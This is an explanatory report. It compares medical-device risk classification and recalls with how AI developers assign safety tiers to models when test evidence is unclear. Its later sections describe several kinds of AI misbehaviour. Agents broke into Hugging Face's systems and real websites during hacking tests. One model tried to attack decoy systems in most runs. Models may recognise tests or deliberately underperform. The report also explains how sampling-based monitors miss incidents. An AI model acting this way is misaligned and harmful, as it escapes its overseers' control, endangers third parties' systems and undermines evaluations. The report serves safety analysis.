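Devices with premarket approval can also have serious design faults. *Premarket clinical evidence strength and recalls of high-risk therapeutic medical devices* (Mooghali, Arshad and colleagues, 2026) covers 193 devices approved from 2014 to 2023. By July 2025, makers had recalled 35.2% of them for serious problems, and 10.4% had a class I recall, according to *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* (Craven, 2026). The main trials typically followed patients for six to nine months, while the median recall came 2.6 years after approval. Class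 I recalls affected 6.3% of devices whose trials had a comparison group treated at the same time and 33.3% of those tested without any comparison group, but most features of a device and its evidence did not predict recalls.

MedTech Dive describes a study that linked device modifications after premarket approval to a 28% higher risk of recall. The study could not show that the modifications caused the increase.

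Finally, recalls usually depend on manufacturers finding the fault themselves. GAO's *Medical Device Recalls* (2025) counted 3,934 recalls in the five fiscal years to September 2024. Manufacturers identified the problem in 96% of them, and FDA ordered none. In 2023 an FDA inspector discovered that a warming blanket for hypothermia patients had burned people's skin and that its manufacturer had not filed the legally required reports of the burns. The manufacturer began a recall in December 2024. A company that looks carefully for faults can therefore have more recalls than a careless company with a worse product.

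### Predicates with recalls of their own

*Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (Kadakia and colleagues, 2023) tested the criticism that 510(k) lets makers base a new device on an older one, called a predicate, that is already known to be faulty. Kadakia and colleagues identified the predicates for 127 of the 156 cleared devices that had class I recalls from 2017 to 2021. Of those 127 devices, 56 (44%) had relied on a predicate with a class I recall of its own.

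That percentage is hard to interpret because every device in the sample had a recall, so the researchers also compared devices based on recalled predicates with matched controls. The devices based on recalled predicates had 6.4 times the controls' risk of a later class I recall (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 11.4). This could be because they inherited design faults, or because recalled predicates tend to be dangerous kinds of product, if the matching did not fully account for this.

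A larger study by Everhart and colleagues found a similar but weaker pattern. It covered 35,176 devices cleared from 2003 to 2018, of which 11% had a class I or II recall, according to FDAnews' *Reforms needed in FDA's 510(k) process, studies say*. Devices based on predicates with three or more ongoing recalls were 81% more likely than average to be recalled themselves, MedTech Dive reports. Devices with older predicates were less likely to be recalled, perhaps because older predicates often have established designs. A predicate's recall history therefore seems to be a better warning sign than its age.

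### Metal-on-metal hips

In a metal-on-metal hip, a metal ball turns inside a metal cup. DePuy, a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary, introduced one, the ASR, in Australia as a resurfacing implant in 2003 and as a conventional total hip in 2004. Australia's joint registry can calculate a failure rate because it tracks both the implants surgeons put in and the revisions, which are operations to replace a failed joint. FDA's injury reports don't show how many patients have the device, so they can't be used to calculate a rate on their own.

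According to *What is happening with hip replacement?* (Graves, 2011), the registry first published concerns about the resurfacing version in 2006. A year later, it reported that surgeons were revising these implants at more than twice the rate of all other resurfacing implants combined. DePuy withdrew both versions from Australia in December 2009. It recalled them worldwide in August 2010, after the registry for England and Wales found that surgeons had revised about 12% to 13% of the implants within five years.

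By then an estimated 93,000 patients had received an ASR. If sales were steady over the seven years, about 50,000 of them received it after the first warning. In Australia, surgeons had revised 11.1% of the resurfacing implants and 13.6% of the conventional ones within six years. For hips with a metal ball and a plastic cup, the figure was 4.2% after seven years. If the Australian rates held elsewhere, the ASR led to roughly 6,000 to 9,000 extra revisions within six years. The estimate is crude because resurfacing patients tend to be younger and more active.

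American regulators had long known that they lacked evidence on these hips. FDA put metal-on-metal total hips in class III in 1987, and an advisory panel voted five to two in 2001 to keep them there. The panel thought there was too little long-term data and that nobody had validated the laboratory wear tests. But the law lets makers of class III device types that date from before 1976 use 510(k) until FDA orders premarket approval. FDA proposed such an order in 2013 and acknowledged in its notice (Federal Register, 2013) that wear tests could underestimate real wear by a factor of ten. *Effective Date of Requirement for Premarket Approval* (FDA, 2016), the final order, set a May 2016 deadline for applications.

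For 29 years FDA had these hip implants in its highest class while accepting the kind of evidence it usually accepts for class II. In Australia the class itself was too low. Some years before the recall, surgeons had asked the regulator to move joint replacements from class IIb to class III, and the regulator made the change in July 2012.

Premarket approval might not have caught the problem either. A trial would need about 150 patients in each group and around six years of follow-up to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between revision rates of 4% and 13%. A trial of six to nine months would probably have missed it.

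### Transvaginal mesh

Pelvic organ prolapse occurs when the bladder, uterus or another organ drops and bulges into the vagina. Surgeons can repair it with the patient's own tissue or reinforce the repair with synthetic mesh. In 2002, FDA cleared the first mesh specifically for prolapse as a class II device through the 510(k) route, which compares a new device with one already legally marketed. *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* (Dhawan, Boric and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis that followed long chains of these comparisons and traced 97% of the surgical meshes cleared from 2013 to 2015 to six devices from before 1976.

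In October 2008 FDA warned of rare but serious complications from mesh used for prolapse and urinary incontinence, after receiving more than 1,000 reports in three years. In July 2011 it said that serious complications were not rare when mesh was placed through the vagina for prolapse, and the mesh had no clear advantage over traditional repair. About 10% of women had mesh erode through tissue within a year. FDA ordered manufacturers to run further studies in 2012, proposed moving the mesh to class III in 2014 and did so in January 2016. In April 2019 it told the remaining manufacturers to stop selling the mesh because they had not shown reasonable assurance that it was safe and effective.

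The order did not apply to mesh for incontinence or to prolapse mesh that surgeons insert through the abdomen. FDA reported in 2022 that the transvaginal mesh had worked about as well after three years as repair with the patient's own tissue, which does not carry the risk of erosion.

The FDA estimated that American surgeons used transvaginal mesh for prolapse about 75,000 times in 2010. If use grew steadily from zero in 2002, about 340,000 women had the operation by the end of 2010. The real figure could be quite different, and this estimate leaves out women treated after 2010.

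| | ASR hip | Transvaginal mesh for prolapse |
|---|---|---|
| First sale | 2003, in Australia | 2002, in the United States |
| First public warning | 2006 (3 years later) | 2008 (6 years later) |
| Stricter requirements | 2012 in Australia (9 years after first sale); 2016 in the United States | 2016 (14 years after first sale) |
| Withdrawal | 2009 in Australia; 2010 worldwide | 2019 |
| Patients treated | About 93,000 worldwide | About 340,000 by the end of 2010 |
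| Of these, after the first warning | About 50,000 | About 140,000 |

The mesh is the clearer case of underclassification. If 10% of women had erosion within a year, a trial of 30 women would have had a 96% chance of including at least one case. A comparison with traditional repair would have needed more women, but far fewer than the thousands who received the mesh every month in 2010.

### Recalls of AI-enabled devices

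*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI-enabled devices to FDA's recall records in November 2024. Sixty of them (6.3%) accounted for 182 recalls. Of these recalls, 43% came within a year of clearance, about twice the share for all 510(k) devices. Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls, possibly because they face pressure to launch early or have better systems for finding faults.

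Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, studied 903 devices authorised up to August 2024, of which 43 had a recall. The raw figures again favour clinical studies:

- with a clinical performance study: 13 recalled out of 505 (2.6%)
- without one: 17 out of 218 (7.8%)
- no information: 13 out of 180 (7.2%)

The gap shrank when the researchers adjusted for other features. For a typical radiology device with no reported safety problems, they estimated a 3.7% chance of recall within a year if it had a clinical study and 4.9% if it did not, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped heavily. Recall rates differed more between products with and without hardware. Makers recalled 12.1% of products that combined software with a physical device, against 2.1% of software-only products. Some of these recalls may have had little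 to do with AI.

Devices with reports of problems in use, such as doctors using the software in ways the maker had not expected, had about three times the recall rate, although that estimate is also very uncertain. If the estimate is right, it is a concern for systems that classify devices by their stated purpose. Recalls probably also miss many of the errors that matter most in diagnostic software, because a doctor who never learns that a program overlooked a tumour cannot report it.

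### The dispute over 510(k)

In a 2011 review commissioned by FDA, an Institute of Medicine committee recommended replacing the 510(k) process. It pointed out that nobody had systematically assessed the devices on sale before 1976 for safety and effectiveness, so a new device could be equivalent to one of them and still be unsafe or ineffective. The committee wanted FDA to design a new system that would combine review before sale with monitoring afterwards. It found the available data too poor to judge whether the devices already on the market were unsafe.

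FDA wanted to improve the 510(k) process and keep it. A spokeswoman had already responded to Zuckerman and colleagues that the 80 recalls should be "kept in perspective". AdvaMed, the main industry association, said the Institute's report did not deserve serious consideration because it proposed replacing a working system with an untested and unspecified one. Maisel's analysis for the Institute gave the defenders some support, since it found that 91.5% of 510(k) devices had not been recalled within six years of clearance.

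Low recall rates don't fully address the committee's argument, which was about what equivalence can prove. But the industry was right that the committee offered no worked-out alternative, and the recall rates make it hard to argue that most cleared devices needed premarket approval. Congress kept the 510(k) process. In 2023 FDA published draft guidance that advised makers to avoid predicates with unresolved safety problems or design-related recalls.

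### What overclassification costs

According to HealthLeaders, Zuckerman and colleagues cited estimates that FDA spent $18,200 reviewing a 510(k) submission and $870,000 reviewing an application for premarket approval. FDA cleared about 2,825 devices a year in Dubin and colleagues' sample. Reviewing all of them for premarket approval instead would have cost the agency about $2.4 billion more a year. Even if this had prevented every class I recall among them, it would have cost about $110 million for each device that avoided such a recall.

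Companies' own costs are larger. In a 2010 survey of more than 200 firms, Josh Makower, a device entrepreneur and investor, and two colleagues put the average cost of bringing a product to market at $31 million through 510(k) and $94 million through premarket approval. Industry and venture capital associations supported the survey, and the firms reported their own figures. Devices that need premarket approval also tend to be more complex, so their class does not account for all of the $63 million difference.

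Delaying a device's approval can lead to deaths. In 2007, Edwards Lifesciences began selling in Europe an aortic valve that doctors insert through a catheter, but FDA did not approve it until November 2011. In the American trial, which Edwards funded, 30.7% of patients too ill for surgery died within a year with the valve, compared with 50.7% of those who had standard care. This implies about 200 more deaths within a year for every 1,000 such patients who went without it. A heart valve clearly belongs in class III, so the delay came from thorough testing rather than overclassification. Doctors also know how much the valve helps largely because of that trial. A similar delay for a device that did not need the testing would harm patients with no offsetting benefit.

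A higher class can also limit patients' legal rights. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2008 that premarket approval blocked an injured patient's claims under state law, although it had allowed similar claims in 1996 over a device with 510(k) clearance.

Requiring premarket approval for one suspect type of device costs much less than requiring it for all types. FDA expected seven applications for metal-on-metal hips. At $870,000 each, the reviews would have cost the agency about $6 million. The companies would have spent much more, but these costs are easier to justify for an implant that thousands of patients later needed to have replaced.

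## How tests come to underestimate what an AI model can do

Regulators can learn from recalls that a medical device was more dangerous than its class suggested. But AI developers usually have to place a model in a tier before anyone outside the company has used it, so they rely on tests. If the tests miss a dangerous ability, the developer may choose too low a tier and leave out safeguards the model needs.

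Passing a capability test is usually stronger evidence than failing one, because a model that fails may only have lacked time, tools or clear instructions.

### Weak elicitation

Elicitation is the prompting, tools, training and effort that testers use to bring out what a model can do. The elicitation gap is the difference between the score testers get and the score a determined user could get.

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its Responsible Scaling Policy and reported that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques. One was chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Another was best-of-*N* sampling, in which the model answers several times and the testers keep the best answer. Best-of-*N* sampling can make a large difference, since even a model that usually fails is likely to succeed at least once in enough attempts.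 Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had seriously underestimated its models.

The review also found that the tests in one domain were not designed to establish the sixfold scaling margin that Anthropic's first policy called for. Under that margin, tests should give a warning while a model is still about a sixfold increase in scale away from the dangerous level. To design such tests, Anthropic needed to know how much ability a sixfold increase adds, but it said its techniques could not predict this with confidence. It relied instead on observation and rough predictions, and considered the risk minimal because abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale.

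Even a well-designed margin of this size would last only about ten months at the ninefold yearly gain that Anthropic later used as an illustration.

A model can also fail a test because nobody has pointed it towards the right question. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave five AI agents the records of 20 real laboratory projects and asked them to choose the next step. The best two met about 41% of the criteria, which were based on what the laboratory had actually decided. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. When given one-sentence hints, they often showed that they had the necessary knowledge. A user with some expertise could supply such hints, so the score without them may underestimate what that user could achieve with the agents. The test is small, and the same company, Gamow Labs, designed and published it.

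### Too little time for long tasks

Testers usually limit how many tokens (words or parts of words) a model can read and write during a task. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), mostly from the UK's AI Security Institute, raised these limits in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026. The models could submit answers repeatedly, and they summarised their earlier work when it grew too long to process at once.

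| Benchmark | Usual token limit | Limit in the study | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
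| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

More computation therefore helps a lot on some tests and hardly at all on others. The two large averages also cover wide differences between models, and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems. Because the researchers used simple, general techniques, they describe their results as a lower bound on what elicitation can achieve.

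Models scored higher with repeated attempts on all five benchmarks. Their best submissions beat their first by 6 points on FrontierMath and 17 points on Humanity's Last Exam. The gain on Humanity's Last Exam was 25 points when models were told whether each answer was right, and 9 points when they were not.

McFadyen and colleagues also used earlier results from two hacking tests. One was a set of 71 capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a system to find hidden text. All ten models tested were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens, so the test did not measure their full ability even with this generous limit.

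The other test was a simulated 32-step network attack with a limit of 100 million tokens. Three of the five models were still making progress at the limit. The other two had levelled off. The oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, seemed unable to get any further, while the newest, Claude Mythos Preview, had apparently levelled off because it had already completed most of the steps. A model can also appear to level off because testers limited its turns or time.

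Newer models usually gained more from large limits because they could solve harder tasks and were more reliable at solving them. A developer that keeps the same small limit from one generation to the next could therefore underestimate its newest model the most. It could also mistake the effect of ending the test too soon for a slowdown in progress.

The right spending limit for a test depends partly on who might misuse the model. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that success on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, rose with the amount spent on each task, but extra spending brought little improvement on a defensive test. A test with a small budget may show what a teenager could do with a model but reveal little about what a criminal group or a state could do.

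### Saturated and narrow benchmarks

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so highly that it no longer separates them. The RAND study *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many biology tasks were no longer informative. Recent progress was concentrated in difficult tasks that may matter more for real risks, so an average over all the tasks would tend to hide it.

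A small gain near the top of a benchmark can also matter more than it seems. Suppose a project has 20 steps, all of which must succeed. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete the project 36% of the time. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time would score only four points higher on a test of single steps, but it will complete the project 82% of the time.

Saturation also makes it harder to rule out a risk. As long as models did worse than experts on biology questions, developers could use the scores as evidence that the risk was low. This became harder in early 2025, when OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities.

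Developers can also compare a new model with an older one they have already judged safe. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body, calls this a relative capability assessment. The comparison works only if the benchmark can still measure a difference between the two models. The report also warns that two models can perform similarly on general tests even when one has improved in a narrow area that matters for the risk.

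### Refusals and models that recognise a test

Testers can mistake a refusal for a lack of ability. In one computer-based virology test, described below, researchers scored refusals as zero. That is reasonable for measuring what a model will do for an ordinary user, but it understates what someone could get from the model by evading its safeguards or stealing a copy.

A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently. An invented company or an unusually tidy problem could reveal the test. If the model then responds more cautiously than it would to a real customer, its score will understate its ability. A model could also deliberately underperform, for example to avoid restrictions. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum expected that developers might increasingly have to consider abilities that make assessments less reliable.

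This problem is harder to correct than a small token limit. Testers can raise the limit and measure the gain, but they cannot simply instruct a model to disregard that it is in a test. They can make the tasks look more like ordinary use and compare the results, although the comparison could still mislead them if the model recognises both versions as tests.

### Trials with novices in the laboratory

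Developers assessing the risk of biological weapons want to know whether a model helps a person do laboratory work, which they cannot learn from exam questions alone. The most direct evidence comes from a randomised trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The trial ran for eight weeks in summer 2025, with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. The researchers gave 77 of them leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 the internet alone.

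Participants worked without instruction in 39 four-hour sessions. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus that laboratories use to carry genes. Together, these tasks stood in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants were told the goals but had to find their own methods and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

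Only four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three core tasks. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by about two and a half.

The results showed some signs that AI helped. In the cell task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days earlier on average. The researchers divided the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, more people completed the step with AI than without it. A later analysis of all the tasks together estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose this analysis after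 seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison.

The trial was too small for such difficult tasks. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rate they observed without AI, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They had also expected growing cells to be hard, requiring skills that people learn from a mentor, but more than half of the novices managed it with the internet alone. A developer that treated this step as the main obstacle to building a weapon would have been relying on a weak barrier.

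AI helped much more with work on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes a question and no AI.

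The models often did better alone than the novices did with the models' help, so a trial with people measures both the model's ability and the user's skill at using it. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to the model, although people who uploaded more pictures were no more likely to succeed with the cells. Novices who learn to use the models better could get more out of them than these participants did.

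### Wrong advice and clumsy hands

Some people took the laboratory result as evidence that novices lack tacit knowledge, the practical skill that comes from doing the work. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) offer another explanation. With colleagues at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and at RAND, they read the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models.

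They focused on the DNA task, in which participants had to choose the right fragments before assembling them. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials, and 12 of them (21%) finished the task. But many had requested several fragments and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used both the right fragments and the right method in their last attempt, so the success rate at the hands-on stage could have been as high as 12 out of 29, or 41%.

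The models often gave wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues, who found that 2026 models no longer make several of the important mistakes, expect that a new trial could find a larger benefit. This is plausible, but 17 of the 29 people who made the right choices still failed, so better advice would not have removed every obstacle.

### Results that arrive too late

Anthropic has said laboratory studies take so long that stronger models are available before the studies end. During the 2025 trial, for example, companies released four leading models, according to reflections by one of the trial's senior authors (METR, 2026). The researchers added new models as they appeared, but participants got GPT-5 only on day 28 of 39 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35. By the time the results came out in February 2026, OpenAI had released GPT-5.2 and Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6.

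The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year of dedicated work. METR's author thinks that a shortage of skilled staff limits such trials more than money does. Developers often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, so the author proposes running trials about twice a year and using them to check whether the quicker tests are reliable.

Models' abilities can change a great deal in six months. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27% on capture-the-flag exercises in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. The second model was a version for coding, so the comparison is not purely between generations, and an OpenAI employee attributed much of the change to models' ability to work for longer. But for someone choosing a tier, the size of the jump matters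 more than the reason for it. In 2024 Anthropic extended the interval between its own tests from three months to six, partly to avoid rushed elicitation. The longer interval would give its staff better measurements, but a model could change more between them.

A developer who tries to allow for this by forecasting may still expect too little progress, as forecasters often have. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd's own projections for the end of 2026, published in March 2025, also expected too little progress, although many critics had accused Todd of believing company hype.

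Other comparisons of forecasts with results are more mixed. The research group Epoch AI found that the median forecasts for 2025 were mostly good. For FrontierMath, the forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. The exception was the hacking benchmark Cybench, where the forecast was 20 points too low. The scenario *AI 2027* predicted very rapid progress, and actual progress was slower. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measured progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised this to about 75%.

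Forecasters made the opposite mistake about the laboratory trial, predicting a large benefit from AI that did not appear. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that experts and superforecasters expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the others to complete the core tasks. Both groups did worse than predicted. People may therefore underestimate how quickly test scores will rise while assuming too readily that high scores carry over outside the test.

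### When tests overstate the danger

Test tasks are often easier than real ones. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model knows there is something to find, and there may be nobody trying to stop it. OpenAI's Fouad Matin told Axios in December 2025 that attacks which depend on persistent trial and error would be "caught pretty easily" in any defended environment. OpenAI has an interest in the answer, and Matin was talking about the models of the time. Still, a score from an undefended exercise should not count as a success rate against a guarded network.

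Generous scoring can overestimate what a model can do. McFadyen and colleagues gave credit if any of a model's submissions was correct, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. When they counted only the first or last submission from models that received no feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks. An attacker who can check each answer, for example by trying a password, does not need the model to identify the right one. But someone following a laboratory procedure may not discover a mistake for days.

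Laboratory evidence is also messier than most exam questions. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) points out that benchmarks often use charts and images chosen for scientific papers. Everyday work includes failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations. This seems to match scientists' experience with AI. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a lot but get less help from it in the laboratory.

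A developer that looked only at the computer-based biology study would therefore probably have overestimated how much the models of 2025 could help a novice in the lab. Tests are likely to be closer to reality for hacking, because real attacks also take place on computers and the model can carry out many of the steps itself. By spring 2026, a version of Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete both of the AI Security Institute's simulated network attacks.

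## How AI developers have decided when the evidence was unclear

Capability tests can make a model look more or less dangerous than it is, so AI developers often have to choose a tier before they know which one is right. In 2025 and 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had to do this for biological weapons, hacking and the automation of AI research. Both companies published at least some of their reasoning, so readers can compare what the companies knew with what they decided.

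### Biological weapons

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its ASL-3 safeguards, which included classifiers to block help with weapons and tighter security for the model's weights. Anthropic had ruled out that its earlier models had reached the threshold for these safeguards. It could not rule this out for Opus 4, though it had not found that the model had reached the threshold.

Under its policy at the time, Anthropic could release a model if the model was far enough below the threshold, or if it had passed the threshold and the company had installed the ASL-3 safeguards and checked that stronger ones were unnecessary. The policy had no separate category for a model whose abilities were unclear, so Anthropic treated Opus 4 as if it had passed the threshold.

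OpenAI made a similar choice in July 2025. It rated ChatGPT agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user, as High in biology without definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. In June, as its models approached the High level, OpenAI had set out plans for stronger safeguards and more testing.

Both companies may have acted before the danger was real, since AI gave novices no clear benefit in the small laboratory trial that summer. Their decisions were reasonable even if the models were harmless. A false alarm meant running extra classifiers and refusing some legitimate questions from biologists, which is much less harmful than helping someone make a weapon.

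The higher tier's safeguards did not cover all use of the models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the classifiers did not run on chats between Anthropic's models and its contractors from May 2025 to April 2026, a gap that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. Contractors are probably less likely than anonymous users to seek a weapon, but anyone who assumed full coverage during those eleven months would have underestimated the risk.

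By February 2026 Anthropic was describing a "zone of ambiguity", where its biology tests could no longer show whether the risk was low or high. It kept the safeguards for known weapons, but it has been less cautious about its higher threshold, which concerns new weapons. In the system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that the model fell short of this threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic again judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 fell short of the threshold, and gave the public version the same biological safeguards as before.

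In 2025, Anthropic moved Opus 4 up a tier because it was not convinced that the model was safe. In 2026, doubt was no longer enough, and Anthropic now has to be convinced that a model is dangerous before it applies the higher tier. The practical difference may be small, because crossing the higher threshold would mainly extend existing protections to more uses.

### OpenAI's Astra

On 6 August 2026, after a few days of internal tests and some expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra, a forthcoming model, had Critical hacking abilities. It had rated its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower, at High. OpenAI announced this the next day. It stopped all internal work with Astra that did not meet new security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training and tests. It also told the White House. Axios' *OpenAI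 slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no leading developer had previously committed to slowing one of its own models because of its hacking abilities.

OpenAI then looked for firmer evidence. A model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown security holes in many critical systems, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but it might have seen some of the answers in training. OpenAI therefore built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better than Sol, and during the test it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

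In separate tests led by experts, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user's account full control. On 1 September OpenAI concluded that the model was Critical. OpenAI was generalising from examples, since one browser and one operating system are not "many" critical systems. This seems fair, because the model had succeeded against software that had been strengthened against attack.

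OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, two days after the Critical finding. OpenAI could move quickly because it had started building the safeguards 25 days before that finding. Waiting for proof would have forced it to choose between a longer delay and a release with weaker protection.

The evidence for the safeguards was also incomplete. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for Sol. About one request in 12 got past the model's own refusals, and OpenAI relied on classifiers and checks on suspicious accounts to catch those. OpenAI itself judged these layers good enough, in the same post where it declared the model Critical.

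According to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, users of the public version could get help with defensive tasks such as reviewing code for security, but could not use the model to create attacks. A small group of testers had access to its advanced hacking abilities, and OpenAI planned to extend that access to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak.

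### What the precautions cost OpenAI

OpenAI's setbacks came partly from Astra and partly from a separate incident earlier in the summer, when its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It held back its largest planned run for longer and restarted it on 28 August. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September.

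When one developer pauses for two weeks, its competitors do not have to stop. At the ninefold yearly gain that Anthropic uses as an illustration, a competitor that kept going would improve by about 9% in that time. This is an upper limit on the progress OpenAI gave up, because much of its other research continued.

Monitoring is a continuing expense. According to OpenAI, it adds about 20% to the computing power used by the monitored activity, though this varies widely between types of work. A company that monitored half of its model activity would therefore need about 10% more computing power to run its models. OpenAI also reported "great cost and delays" from rebuilding its research environments, but did not say how much it spent.

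Precautions also burden users. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI expected its restrictions to block some legitimate work by agencies and businesses to fix security holes. OpenAI warned that its monitors could also stop long-running tasks unrelated to security. A precaution against hacking can therefore leave some systems easier to hack, which is the kind of trade-off Sunstein says people overlook when they think about precaution. Giving trusted defenders access first reduces this problem, but it requires someone to decide which defenders to trust.

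### Misjudged risks during testing

The break-in at Hugging Face happened while OpenAI's agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Astra was not involved. The incident suggests that developers can underestimate the danger of their tests, even if they classify the model correctly.

Before the incident, OpenAI had in effect sorted its internal work into tiers. It mainly monitored internal use of its most advanced models and its main reinforcement learning runs. It considered these the riskiest because they combined strong abilities with access to tools and sensitive systems. Other runs also used tools, but the monitoring did not cover all of them. A company that mainly monitors what it already considers risky learns little about whether the rest is safe, and the same problem arises with the lower classes of medical device.

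OpenAI did not say in its posts of 18 August and 1 September that the ExploitGym runs were in the unmonitored part, but its remedy is consistent with that explanation. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all tests that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as Sol. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they cannot, they are expected to pause the work.

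OpenAI also believes that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the break-in. If so, the model was under weaker control in the laboratory than it would have been with a customer. Testers have good reason to remove safeguards, because refusals can hide a model's capabilities, but they then depend on the test environment to contain the model.

OpenAI later built a test with decoy targets to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing a very hard task. Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to reach the decoys in 56% of the runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI did not give the number of runs in its announcement. If there were 100, the rule of three would still allow a true rate of up to 3% for Astra. A model that recognised the decoys might also have behaved better than usual.

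After the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic reviewed its own past tests. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the company found 141,006 runs in which a model had internet access that the testers did not intend, including three incidents in which a model hacked real websites. Anthropic evidently had records of these runs, but nobody noticed the problem at the time, so its monitors either did not cover the runs or missed what happened.

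The three incidents amounted to about one in 47,000 runs, so checking a sample would have been an unreliable way to find them. A reviewer who read a random quarter of the runs would have had a 58% chance of seeing at least one, and would have had to read 63% for a 95% chance. Checking whether the test environment could reach the internet would have been much easier, because it could in every one of these runs.

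Anthropic's monitoring of everyday internal use also relies partly on samples. One of its monitors examines a quarter of the potentially consequential actions in common coding tools. A second stage of filtering reduces false alarms about 185-fold, but in two cases it also discarded most of the real alarms. Staff read about 50 of the remaining records a week. Some filtering is necessary when so few people are available, but it makes the absence of confirmed alarms weak evidence that nothing has gone wrong.

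According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent security incidents. It did not slow development broadly.

### A threshold that no single model crosses

The evidence on automated AI research is harder to interpret because Anthropic can meet its threshold by doubling the whole company's pace of progress.

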